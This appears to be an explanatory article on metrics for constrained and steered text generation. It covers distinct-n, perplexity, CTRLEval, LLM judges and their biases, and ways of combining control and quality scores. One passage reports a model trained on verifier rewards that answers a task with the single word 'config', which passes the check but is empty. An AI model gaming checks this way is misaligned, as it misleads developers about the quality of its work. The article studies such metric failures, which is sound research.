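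Ignoring punctuation and capitals, one copy of the sentence has ten words and nine word pairs. Six of the pairs are different: "if you", "you are", "are a", "a carrot", "carrot then" and "then you". Distinct-2 is therefore $6/9\approx0.67$. A second copy raises the total to 19 pairs but adds only one new one, "carrot if", so the score falls to $7/19\approx0.37$. With five copies it is $7/49\approx0.14$. Some researchers divide by the number of tokens instead of n-grams, which makes little difference except in very short texts.

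Distinct-n also falls as good writing gets longer, because common pairs such as "of the" recur. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found a roughly linear decline with length in conversation datasets and proposed an adjusted version that accounts for the repetition expected at each length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) instead ranks each response only against others with the same word count, using 800,000 machine-written stories as the reference. Tests of length constraints need some correction of this kind, because otherwise a limit that shortens responses from 300 words to 100 will seem to make them more diverse.

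It also matters whether researchers compute the score for each text or over many texts together. Lorandi and Belz pool the outputs for each topic. In their topic test, an older system, CTRL, had the best perplexity and SLOR, but its distinct-2 was 4.2%, while every other system scored at least 31%. A pooled score can't show whether individual CTRL texts were repetitive or merely resembled one another.

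### Testing the automatic measures

Macocco and colleagues compared these measures with fluency ratings from an LLM judge. They used prompting, fine-tuning or activation steering to make eight open models write texts on 60 concepts. Across 48 combinations of model and method, judged fluency had a rank correlation of 0 with perplexity and 0.81 with the ratio of different words to total words in each text (equivalent to distinct-1).

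Perplexity was an unreliable measure of quality. The carrot text was terrible but had low perplexity because it was predictable, while fine-tuned models produced good sentences with high perplexity, such as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". The word ratio worked well because steering damaged the text mainly by making it repetitive. It would probably be less useful for text that is bad but not repetitive, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler damage.

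Using perplexity and a diversity measure together helps, but a text can score well on both without being good. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) examines models that generate text by refining a whole passage in parallel instead of adding one token at a time. Researchers usually evaluate these models by the perplexity of their output and the entropy of the words in each text. Entropy is higher when a text uses many different words evenly. Franca and Tong wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. Its output begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of".

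| Source of text | Perplexity (lower is better) | Word entropy (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Plaid, a trained model | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| Repeated list of common tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 |

The list beats the trained model on both measures. To explain this, Franca and Tong split the logarithm of perplexity into two parts. For a generator $G$, a scorer $R$ and texts of $L$ tokens,

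$$\ln\text{PPL}=\frac{1}{L}\Big(H(G)+D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)\Big)$$

The entropy $H(G)$ measures the variety among the generator's texts, and the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far they depart from what the scorer would produce. Perplexity can therefore improve because the texts become more realistic or because they become more alike. A generator that always outputs the scorer's most probable text gets the best score. Word entropy within each text doesn't detect this lack of variety, since a generator can keep repeating one text that has varied words.

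### Scoring quality by filling in blanks

*CTRLEval* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tried to make probabilities more informative by using them to score coherence, consistency and attribute relevance separately. It computed these scores with PEGASUS, a model trained to fill in missing parts of a text.

For coherence, they remove one sentence at a time and compute how probable it is given all the others. If the text has $M$ sentences and $Y_{\setminus j}$ is the text without sentence $Y_j$, the score is

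$$S_{\text{coh}}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j\ln P(Y_j\mid Y_{\setminus j})$$

The weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and are larger for sentences that contain a rare word, since specific sentences matter more to the whole. Consistency measures whether the text fits the opening words the system had to continue. Its score is a weighted sum of two log-probabilities from PEGASUS, one for the continuation given the opening and one for the opening given the continuation.

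Attribute relevance measures control. To check for positive sentiment, Ke and colleagues add a phrase such as "It was ___" to the text and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" in the blank. If these are 0.06 and 0.02, the score for positive sentiment is $0.06/(0.06+0.02)=0.75$. They combine 72 such templates for sentiment and 32 for topic so that the result doesn't depend on a single wording.

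They tested the scores on 1,320 texts from four systems of the time, including Dathathri and colleagues' steering method. Five people rated each text from 1 to 5 on each aspect. The table gives the correlation between the automatic scores and the average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Aspect | CTRLEval, sentiment task | Best other measure, sentiment task | CTRLEval, topic task | Best other measure, topic task |
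|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Consistency | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

On the sentiment task, the best other measure was perplexity under PEGASUS. CTRLEval improved on it, but a correlation of 0.44 explains only about a fifth of the variation in human ratings ($0.44^2\approx0.19$), and a correlation of 0.24 explains about 6%. For attribute relevance, the correlations were 0.29 on sentiment and 0.52 on topic. These correlations are too low for judging individual texts, though averages over many texts may still be informative.

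The coherence score probably also rewards repetition, because a missing sentence is easy to restore if the text contains a copy of it. None of the three scores measures whether a text is true or complete.

### What LLM judges rate

An LLM judge can in principle rate any aspect of language or substance, and the definition in its prompt determines what the score means.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for activation steering, scores text on scales from 0 to 2. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the AxBench prompts. For fluency, 0 means incomprehensible or repetitive, 1 means noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 means almost perfect. Two separate prompts cover how closely the text relates to the instruction and how fully the chosen concept appears. The instruction prompt limits the judge to topic and excludes informativeness.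 So the polished text about the moon should get full marks for both fluency and instruction relevance, despite the missing explanation.

For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues use scales from 0 to 100, with sample passages as reference points. A passage of stuttering word salad scores 15 for fluency, an understandable but clumsy passage scores 55, and a natural passage scores 95. A finer scale lets judges distinguish more levels between "awkward" and "perfect", although they may not do so consistently.

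Ratings from 1 to 10, such as those of Yoon and colleagues, usually cover the whole answer, so they combine substance with everything else. A 5 could go to a polished but empty text or to a substantive one with broken grammar, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

Counting factual claims isolates substance. It is a form of content-only evaluation, which scores what an output says without scoring its form or its writing. A researcher lists the facts that a good answer should contain, and a judge checks each one. For the moon's phases, the list might be:

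- Moonlight is reflected sunlight.
- The sun always lights half of the moon.
- The moon circles Earth.
- We see different amounts of the lit half as it does so.
- The cycle takes about a month.

The broken text covers all five, although a strict judge might want the reflection stated more clearly, while the polished text covers none. Coverage doesn't measure added falsehoods, so accuracy has to be scored separately. But an answer that says nothing contains no false claims, so TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common falsehoods, uses one trained judge for truthfulness and another for informativeness.

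### Checking judges against people

In October 2026, Xenos and colleagues published a human study that checked the AxBench judges. Twenty-three people rated 296 responses, which came from an unsteered model and four steering methods. Each person rated 17 or 18 responses without knowing which method had produced them.

Raters went through three screens in a fixed order and could not go back. They scored fluency on the first screen, which showed only the response. The second screen added the instruction, and raters scored relevance. They scored the concept on the third. This order kept them from lowering a response's fluency score for being off topic. Before starting, each rater had to give a fluency score of 0 to a response that repeated one sentence three times, and pass a similar test on the concept scale.

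| Scale | Exact agreement between raters | Gwet's AC2 between raters | Rank correlation of people with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 71.1% | 0.780 | 0.194 |
| Instruction relevance | 67.4% | 0.796 | 0.548 |
| Concept | 54.8% | 0.508 | 0.548 |

Gwet's AC2 corrects for chance agreement and remains usable when most ratings are the same. The agreement figures cover only the 94 responses that more than one person rated.

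People and the judge put all five methods in the same order when the three ratings were combined into one score, but they barely agreed on the fluency of individual responses. People gave 77% of responses the top fluency score, while the judge gave 59% of them a 1. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to this difference in strictness and to the lack of variation in the human scores. Both surely contribute, but the human fluency ratings are also weak evidence. Two raters who each independently gave the top score 77% of the time would agree on it in 59% of cases by chance ($0.77^2\approx0.59$), not far below the observed 71.1%. The average human rating was 0.33 points higher than the judge's. Adding 0.33 to the judge's scores would align the averages, but people and the judge would still order the responses differently.

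Macocco and colleagues got better agreement on fluency with a different judge and similar prompts. They rated about 1,200 texts themselves without knowing the source of each, and their fluency score matched the judge's for 85% of them. The chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.82 between the human raters on a small shared sample. Many of these texts came from steered base models and were badly repetitive, whereas Xenos and colleagues used instruction-tuned models at their best settings. The two studies use different statistics, but together they suggest that judges detect broken text much more reliably than they distinguish degrees of good writing.

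### Known faults and remedies

Becker and colleagues list several systematic faults in LLM judges, including position bias in pairwise comparison. A judge may also give higher scores to longer responses, or to text in its own style. Length bias is especially damaging in research on constraints, because the judge would give a response a lower score for obeying a word limit.

Shuffling the order removes position bias only on average, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. The review recommends a statistical correction for length and a fixed set of criteria for inconsistent standards. It gives no figures for how much any of these remedies helps.

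Judges can score too generously. The judge used by Macocco and colleagues gave 72% of texts the top score for following the instruction, so the scale could hardly separate good systems from better ones. Pairwise comparison avoids this ceiling. The AxBench judge, however, was stricter about fluency than people were.

Judges can also mix up criteria, for example by lowering a fluency score because the content is wrong. AxBench sends the judge a separate request for each scale, so one rating can't influence the next. Xenos and colleagues found that human raters also mixed up criteria. Raters marked down lists and headings as bad writing, and marked down a concept for being out of place when they were asked only whether it was present. The researchers added explicit instructions against both.

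Vague criteria can cause as much disagreement as bias does. In the study by Macocco and colleagues, kappa for instruction following was only 0.46. The judge gave 176 texts a 2 where the human raters gave a 1, and most of these cases followed one pattern. For example, when asked to "explain a belief", a model defined the word "belief". The judge scored this as following the instruction, while the human raters thought the model should have picked a belief and explained it. Allowing for this difference in interpretation brought agreement close to the level for the other scales, so a sentence in the prompt clarifying this might have prevented most of the gap.

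## Why neither score can stand in for the other

A few lines of code can check a word limit, but scoring text quality requires human raters or an LLM judge, and both make mistakes. Checking constraints can't replace that work, because texts that meet their constraints aren't necessarily good. A high quality score doesn't show that texts meet their constraints either. More accurate verifiers and judges wouldn't change this, because each lacks information that the other's score depends on.

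### The argument in four premises

1. A verifier receives the text and the constraint but not the request.
2. For almost any constraint, many poor texts meet it.
3. A good text can break the constraint.
4. A judge that rates a text only as an answer to the request does not receive the constraint.

The verifier for the comma ban passes response A whether the user asked about the moon or mortgage rates. Its result doesn't depend on the request, so it can't measure how well the text answers it.

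Poor texts that pass are easy to find. Sorting the words of response A alphabetically produces gibberish that still has 88 words and no commas. Verifiers for length and for required or banned words ignore word order, so every good text that passes has a huge number of scrambled versions that also pass. Models seldom write scrambled text, but they do write empty text. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a small model had to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. It gave a three-sentence explanation. After training on verifier rewards, it answered "config". Both responses passed, but a judge gave the first 7 out of 10 and the second 1.

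How much a pass tells us about quality depends on how often good and poor texts pass:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{poor})}$$

Suppose half of a model's responses are good, and 90% of the good ones and 80% of the poor ones meet a constraint. A response that meets the constraint then has a 53% chance of being good, up from 50%. If instead 60% of the good ones and 95% of the poor ones meet it, that chance falls to 39%. This might happen when an empty answer is the easiest way to meet a hard constraint.

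Response C has the opposite problem. It explains the moon's phases well but contains seven commas. A judge that rates it against the request alone has no reason to mark it down, so a model that ignored every constraint could still get excellent quality scores.

Adding constraints to the verifier to keep out bad texts can also make it reject good ones. *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained* (2026) analyses checkers that accept a response if it meets a large enough share of the constraints on a list. Such a checker may accept bad responses if the list omits a necessary constraint, and may reject good responses if the list includes an unnecessary one that they break. For example, a good response that meets four of five constraints just reaches a threshold of 80%. If we add an unnecessary constraint that it breaks, its share falls to four of six, or 67%, and the checker rejects it. Requiring the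 word "sunlight" would count against Response C in this way, because it explains the phases without using that word.

### The two terms in Bayes' rule

Yoon and colleagues express the same argument with probabilities. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ a response. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x,c)\ \propto\ p(y\mid x)\times p(c\mid y,x)$$

The left-hand side is the probability the response should have when the prompt contains both the request and the constraints. On the right, $p(c\mid y,x)$ is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which is 1 or 0 if a program can check them. The other factor, $p(y\mid x)$, is the probability of the response given the request alone.

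The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". We turn the products into probabilities by dividing them by $p(c\mid x)$, the probability that a response to the request alone happens to meet the constraints. This is the baseline pass rate with the constraint deleted. Dividing by it doesn't change how the responses rank, because it is the same for all of them.

To see how the terms combine, suppose a model given only the request could write just the four responses about the moon, with the invented probabilities below.

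| Response | $p(y\mid x)$ | $p(c\mid y,x)$ | Product | $p(y\mid x,c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, no commas) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| B (empty, no commas) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| C (good, with commas) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (false, with commas) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.35, the baseline pass rate, and dividing each product by 0.35 gives the last column. A ranks first only when the two terms are multiplied, because the verifier's term alone doesn't distinguish A from B and the request's term alone ranks C highest.

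The verifier's term removes every text with a comma. A comma-free explanation then competes only with other comma-free texts, so it doesn't matter that such explanations are unusual.

The decomposition shows which information a verifier score omits, but $p(y\mid x)$ is not itself a measure of quality. Repetitive text can score very well, as it can on perplexity, and long texts score badly unless we average the log-probability over the tokens. Yoon and colleagues therefore use the average, and their training method rewards it only within a limited range.

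### What each evaluator receives

The same reasoning applies to other evaluators. The last column of the table lists failures that an evaluator cannot detect, either because it lacks the necessary input or because its scoring rule leaves them out.

| Evaluator | Text | Request | Constraint | Reference answer | Failures it must miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Yes | No | Yes | No | Empty, false or off-topic text |
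| Perplexity or a fluency judge | Yes | No | No | No | Off-topic text, broken constraints |
| Judge of one soft constraint | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | Faults unrelated to that constraint |
| Quality judge given only the request | Yes | Yes | No | No | Broken constraints |
| Quality judge given the full prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None in principle |
| Content-only check | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes | Broken format, weak writing |

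A content-only check gives full marks to the ungrammatical text about the moon ("Moon not make light"). Response C would also score well, despite its commas.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use a check of this kind, in which GPT-4o extracts factual claims from a model's unconstrained response and looks for each one in the constrained response. The extraction prompt excludes framing sentences and transitions, and the matching accepts loose paraphrases. These rules prevent rewording from being counted as lost content, but they also mean that the score doesn't measure how well the text is written. Because the unconstrained response is the reference, new facts in the constrained response don't raise the score, and errors in the reference count as claims to preserve.

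A quality score that ignores length is useful when only content matters. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six LLM judges graded answers against lists of criteria. Three sets of answers averaged about 230 characters and three averaged about 520, but the two groups had nearly equal mean scores, at 0.875 and 0.868. The judges rewarded answers for the criteria they covered and gave no credit for extra length. If users had set a limit of 250 characters, the scores wouldn't have shown which answers exceeded it.

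A quality judge that sees the full prompt can notice both kinds of failure, but its score doesn't show which one occurred. When the prompt forbids commas, a 6 out of 10 could mean a mediocre explanation without commas or an excellent one with seven, and a developer would fix these in different ways. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, identified this as an obstacle for the field. They found that checking whether a text meets a constraint is feasible, but evaluating this jointly with relevance or coherence is much harder.

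### When the constraint is about quality

Some constraints can't be separated from quality, although the argument so far depends on that separation. Gârbacea and Mei define a constraint as any testable statement about the output, and their examples include readability and factual accuracy. ComplexBench, one of the benchmarks Yoon and colleagues use, has a category of "utility" constraints that covers whether an answer is useful and true. A prompt can also ask for quality directly, for example by ending with "be clear".

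No short program can check a constraint like "be clear". *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o-mini to rate compliance from 0 to 10 when simple rules can't check a constraint. For "be clear", this judge would do much the same job as a quality judge that rates clarity, so the two scores should agree.

When a constraint names a quality, such as clarity, the constraint score and the quality score overlap only on that quality. The response "The moon has phases. The phases change." is clear but explains nothing. Clarity is therefore evidence of quality, but it can't replace a score for accuracy or coverage. Researchers also have to decide which score should include clarity, because if both do, a clear response gets credit for it twice.

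### When the constraint rules out good text

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), who introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear more than once. A recipe normally repeats its ingredients and needs "the" and "and" throughout. Another example is a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. A poor summary written under that rule is weak evidence of how well a model can summarise. To keep such conflicts out of IFBench, they manually checked for prompts where a model could fulfil only the task or only the constraint.

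If a low quality score may just reflect a harsh constraint, it seems unfair to blame the model for it. The answer is to split the loss of quality into two parts. Let $q_0$ be the quality of the best possible text for the request, $q_c$ the quality of the best text that also meets the constraint, and $q$ the quality of the text the model wrote under the constraint. Then

$$q_0-q=\underbrace{(q_0-q_c)}_{\text{inherent cost}}+\underbrace{(q_c-q)}_{\text{avoidable cost}}$$

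The inherent quality loss depends on the request and the constraint, and no model can avoid it while complying. It is never negative, because an unconstrained writer can choose any text that a constrained writer can. The avoidable loss depends on the model. If the best explanation of the moon's phases would score 9, and response A is the best possible one without commas and scores 8, the inherent loss is 1. If response B scores 2, its avoidable loss is 6.

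It is easy to overestimate the inherent cost. The tiramisu constraint looks hopeless, but this invented recipe meets it:

"Whisk four yolks with 80g sugar. Fold in 500g mascarpone. Dip 24 ladyfingers into cold espresso. Layer both, dust cocoa on top, chill overnight."

A cook who had made tiramisu before could use the recipe, but it lacks the detail a beginner needs. Adding that detail gets harder as the common words run out, so some loss of quality is unavoidable under the constraint. A model that returned only a list of ingredients, however, would have lost much more quality than necessary.

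### Estimating the two costs

The highest quality score possible under the constraint, $q_c$, is unknown because nobody can search every possible text. However, the score of any text that meets the constraint is a lower bound on $q_c$. If someone finds a compliant text that scores 8 and a model's text scored 2, the model's avoidable quality loss is at least 6 and the inherent quality loss is at most $q_0-8$. Finding a better compliant text would raise the first bound and lower the second.

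Compliant texts can come from skilled human writers, from other models or from many attempts by the same model. They can also come from a two-pass test, in which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues have the model answer freely and then rewrite its answer to meet the constraint. If the rewrite is better than the direct attempt, the difference was avoidable. Any remaining loss is not necessarily inherent, since the model may also be bad at rewriting.

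A researcher who keeps the highest-rated of many attempts will tend to overestimate $q_c$, because some texts get the top rating by luck. Having a second judge rate the chosen text would reduce this error.

Qi and colleagues avoid the search by working backwards from successful answers. They collect tasks that a model has solved and derive explicit constraints from each answer, such as its number of sentences or its method of reasoning. When they add these constraints to the task, they know that a text can meet them and solve the task, because the model has already written one. If the model now fails the task, the failure was avoidable. However, because the constraints fit answers the model would write anyway, they may be milder than those users impose. The design also tests whether the model solves the task, so it can't show that constraints inherently lower the quality of the writing.

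The best unconstrained text is just as hard to find, so researchers usually substitute the model's answer to the request without the constraint. That answer may be poor, and then a constraint can appear to improve the text. When GPT-4o judged answers in pairs, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 5.53 out of 10 for comprehensiveness without a constraint and 7.08 when the prompt banned commas and lists. The prompt with the ban also told the model to write "in flowing prose paragraphs", which may have helped a base model that tends to drift away from the question. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the best text under the constraint is better than the best text without it.

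Comparing systems avoids part of the problem, because two systems that follow the same constraint on the same request face the same unavoidable loss of quality. If one text scores 8 and the other 5, the lower-scoring system could have avoided the 3-point difference. The comparison fails when one system ignores the constraint, because that system avoids the loss entirely and may appear to write better.

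### When success looks like damage

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards punctuation marks, and it writes "The moon ; ; circles : the Earth". The text contains the requested concept, but a fluency judge would give it a low score. Xenos and colleagues left such concepts out of their human study for this reason.

Whether steering toward punctuation necessarily lowers text quality depends on what the researcher wants. A good writer can use plenty of semicolons in a fluent paragraph, so the damage is avoidable if the punctuation only has to be frequent. But any text with punctuation where it doesn't belong will read badly, so if that is the goal, the quality score can't be used to distinguish successful steering from a model that has broken down. A researcher could compare the output with text that a person wrote to the same specification, but it is simpler to leave the concept out, as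 Xenos and colleagues did.

### Whether the quality judge should know the constraint

A judge that isn't told about the comma ban may mark response A down for its many short sentences, even though they come from following the instruction. A judge that is told may mark C down for its commas, although the verifier has already failed it. The invented scores below show how much it can matter whether the judge is told.

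| Response | Verifier | Quality, judge unaware of the ban | Quality, judge aware of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, no commas) | Pass | 7 | 8 |
| C (good, with commas) | Fail | 9 | 6 |

The unaware judge prefers C, and the aware judge prefers A. If a researcher combines the aware judge's scores with the verifier's, A gets credit twice for its compliance.

Pyatkin and colleagues remove the constraint from the judge's prompt so that the judge is unaware of it. Yoon and colleagues do the same, but their scoring instructions, which follow those of Pyatkin and colleagues, still include how well the response "conforms to the constraints" as a criterion. A judge could ignore that phrase or look for constraints that aren't there. Because the same wording is used for responses written with and without the constraint, it probably affects the individual scores more than the comparison between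 them.

An informed judge may well count compliance twice. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that LLM judges' scores for different aspects of quality, such as fluency and faithfulness, correlated more strongly with each other than human scores did. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar halo effect, in which a judge scoring several criteria tends to give them all similar scores.

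Li and colleagues also tested whether extra information helps judges. With a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 picked the better of two responses 74.0% of the time, up from 69.2% without one. They then rewrote the worse responses to imitate superficial features of the reference without changing their meaning. On these pairs, the reference made the judge slightly less accurate. A constraint in the judge's prompt could likewise help the judge understand the text while drawing its attention to an easily imitated feature.

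A judge may distinguish between criteria even when its scores for them are highly correlated. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined the internal activations of two judges. The features that tracked summary quality differed much more between criteria than between two samples for the same criterion. This suggests that the judges process the criteria separately, even if their final scores partly blend them. Some correlation is also legitimate, because good essays tend to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore measures halo in LLM essay scores against trained human raters instead of treating all correlation as error.

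AxBench and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) both use a separate request for each criterion, which should reduce blending between criteria. But a judge that rates only quality may still give a text a lower score for breaking a constraint.

Several studies instead tell the judge which feature to ignore. *LongWriter* (2024) scored length by formula and told its quality judge to ignore it. *LIFEBench* (2025) did the same, partly to catch models that reached a required length by adding repetitive or meaningless content. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues told the judge in their independent scoring to assess quality regardless of formatting constraints. For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues told their judge not to count strong expression of the requested trait as drifting off task.

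Telling a judge to ignore a feature such as length removes the direct reward or penalty for that feature, but not its effects on the rest of the text. A 50-word answer will usually have less depth than a 500-word one, so a judge that ignores length may still give it a lower score for depth. That score is correct as a measure of how good the text is, but unfair as a measure of how well the model wrote within the limit.

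The choice of judge should therefore depend on which loss of quality a researcher wants to measure. A judge that isn't told the constraint compares the text with any possible answer to the request, so its score reflects the inherent and avoidable losses together. To isolate the avoidable loss, the researcher needs to give the judge the constraint and have it compare the text with the best one that meets it. The prompt could say that the writer had to avoid commas, and that the judge should neither reward nor penalise the presence of commas. The judge may not be able to produce the best comma-free explanation for comparison, so a strong compliant example would help, but including one risks the bias that Li and colleagues found with references.

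Scoring every response under both prompts would also be useful. If compliant responses score higher when the prompt states the constraint, the judge may be allowing for the loss of quality that the constraint makes unavoidable, or it may be rewarding compliance itself. If non-compliant responses score lower, the judge is counting the violation in the quality score.

### Separate scores can still be correlated

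Control and quality can be measured separately even if they are statistically dependent. Height and weight, for example, are strongly correlated, but a person's weight is not enough to determine their height.

Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, tries to show that the two scores are independent. Nine models had to explain eight concepts, such as photosynthesis and recursion, in exactly 35 words. Prompts ranged from about 2 to 135 words, and three LLM judges scored each explanation for word count and accuracy. The correlation between the scores was 0.193 (95% confidence interval −0.025 to 0.396). Baxi concludes that the scores are statistically independent because the correlation was not significant.

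The result doesn't support that conclusion. The interval includes zero but extends to a moderate correlation of almost 0.4, so the study can't rule out a real relationship. The judges agreed poorly on accuracy (kappa 0.25), and noisy scores make a correlation look weaker than it is. However, the same judges gave both scores, so a halo effect could have made the correlation look stronger. The paper also gives its sample as 72 experiments in some places and 81 in others. None of these problems affects its useful finding that some explanations were accurate but missed the word count, while others met the word count but were inaccurate.

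The relationship between the two scores also varies between models. Pyatkin and colleagues compared IFBench accuracy with a judge's ratings of the same responses for four models from 2024 and 2025. The correlation was most positive for Tülu 3 70B and most negative for Qwen2.5 72B. They interpret the negative correlation as a tendency to put the constraint ahead of the task. A researcher who calibrated a verifier score against quality on Tülu 3 would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about Qwen2.5. Among the newer models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality.

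## Combining the two scores and comparing systems

Someone choosing between two models usually wants a ranking, so researchers often combine the control score and the quality score into one joint score. Every formula for a joint score sets how much lost quality a gain in control can offset, usually implicitly. The result also depends on whether researchers combine the two scores for each response or first average each score across responses.

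### Two models with the same averages

Suppose Model X answers the moon-phases prompt with response A (good, no commas) half the time and response D (false, with commas) the other half. Model Y gives response B (empty, no commas) half the time and response C (good, with commas) the other half. A response scores 1 for control if it has no commas and 1 for quality if it explains the phases well. Otherwise, it scores 0 on that measure. Both models average 0.5 on control and 0.5 on quality, but half of Model X's responses meet both requirements and none of Model Y's do.

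Let $c_i$ and $q_i$ be the control and quality scores of response $i$, and $\bar c$ and $\bar q$ their averages over $n$ responses. Multiplying the averages gives 0.25 for both models. Multiplying the two scores of each response and then averaging gives 0.5 for Model X and 0 for Model Y. The two calculations differ by the covariance, which is positive when high control and high quality tend to occur in the same responses:

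$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,q_i=\bar c\,\bar q+\text{cov}(c,q)$$

The covariance is 0.25 for Model X and −0.25 for Model Y.

| Way of combining the scores | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Report both averages | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Mean of the two averages | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of the two averages | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product for each response, then averaged | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean for each response, then averaged | 0.5 | 0 |
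| Share of responses that pass on both | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quality among compliant responses only | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary mean can't distinguish the models even if the researcher computes it for each response first, because the order of averaging doesn't change the result.

Real models differ in this way too. Pyatkin and colleagues found a positive correlation for Tülu 3 70B and a negative one for Qwen2.5 72B. Multiplying the average scores would therefore give Tülu 3 a lower result, and Qwen2.5 a higher one, than multiplying the scores for each response and averaging the products.

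### What each joint score rewards

Reporting both averages leaves readers to decide how to weigh controllability against quality. This suits readers who know what they need, such as a developer whose form rejects any text over the character limit. The averages don't show whether the compliant responses are also the good ones, but researchers could easily add this by reporting how many responses are compliant and good, compliant and poor, non-compliant and good, and non-compliant and poor.

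Averaging the two scores lets a gain in quality offset an equal loss in control, however low either score is. For example, a model that writes perfectly but ignores every constraint gets 0.5.

Multiplying the two scores penalises imbalance. If control is 0.9 and quality is 0.3, raising quality by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the product, while raising control by 0.1 adds only 0.03. *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the average coherence of stories by the average share of constraints they meet. Multiplication also requires a true zero on each scale. If a judge rates quality from 1 to 5 and the rating is divided by 5, a worthless text that meets its constraint still scores 0.2.

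The harmonic mean is common in research on activation steering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, take it over from AxBench. With $C$, $I$ and $F$ for the AxBench judge's ratings of concept, instruction relevance and fluency, each from 0 to 2, the joint score is

$$O=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C}+\dfrac{1}{I}+\dfrac{1}{F}}$$

with $O=0$ if any of the three is 0. They compute it for each response before averaging, so it would tell Model X from Model Y.

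With whole-number ratings, $O$ can take only five values: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. If a response has full marks for relevance and fluency, raising its concept rating from 0 to 1 lifts the joint score from 0 to 1.5, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5. The judge's decision between "absent" and "partly present" therefore counts three times as much as its decision between "partly" and "clearly present". An unsteered model scores close to zero however good its text is, because the concept rarely appears without steering.

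*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three ratings to choose where and how strongly to steer. At the best settings, its three models average between 1.18 and 1.27. An average of 1.2 could mean that every response clearly shows the concept but is only partly relevant and partly fluent (ratings of 2, 1 and 1). It could also mean that 60% of responses are perfect and 40% are failures. A user who can discard bad drafts would much prefer the second case, so the distribution of scores is worth publishing along with the average.

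### Passing on both

Another option is to set a minimum for control, $\tau_c$, and one for quality, $\tau_q$, and report the share of responses that reach both:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[c_i\ge\tau_c \text{ and } q_i\ge\tau_q\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. This score is easy to explain as the share of responses a user could accept, but it depends heavily on the minimum. If the minimum for quality is 7 out of 10, a model whose responses all comply and score 6 gets 0%, while one whose responses all comply and score 7 gets 100%. Researchers should choose the minimum before they see the results, or report scores for several minimums.

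Lorandi and Belz show the difference between averaging two scores and requiring a pass on both, but their scores are for two control attributes rather than for control and quality. Their systems had to write texts with one of two sentiments and one of four topics.

| System | Correct sentiment | Correct topic | Average of the two | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
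| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted without examples | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Earlier studies usually reported the average of the accuracies. For Multi CTG, a system that ignored its instructions would get the sentiment right half of the time and the topic a quarter of the time. Its average would be 37.5%, which could be mistaken for weak control. It would get both right only 12.5% of the time.

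In all four rows, the last column is close to the product of the first two, so errors in sentiment and topic were nearly independent. Multiplying averages is a reasonable approximation in that case, but we can't assume that control and quality are also nearly independent.

### Looking only at compliant responses

Some researchers drop the responses that break the constraint and average the quality of the rest:

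$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\,q_i}{\sum_i c_i}\qquad\text{with } c_i=1 \text{ for a pass and } 0 \text{ for a failure}$$

This answers the reasonable question of how good a response is once it has passed the filter. But failures don't lower the model's score, and two models rarely pass on the same set of prompts.

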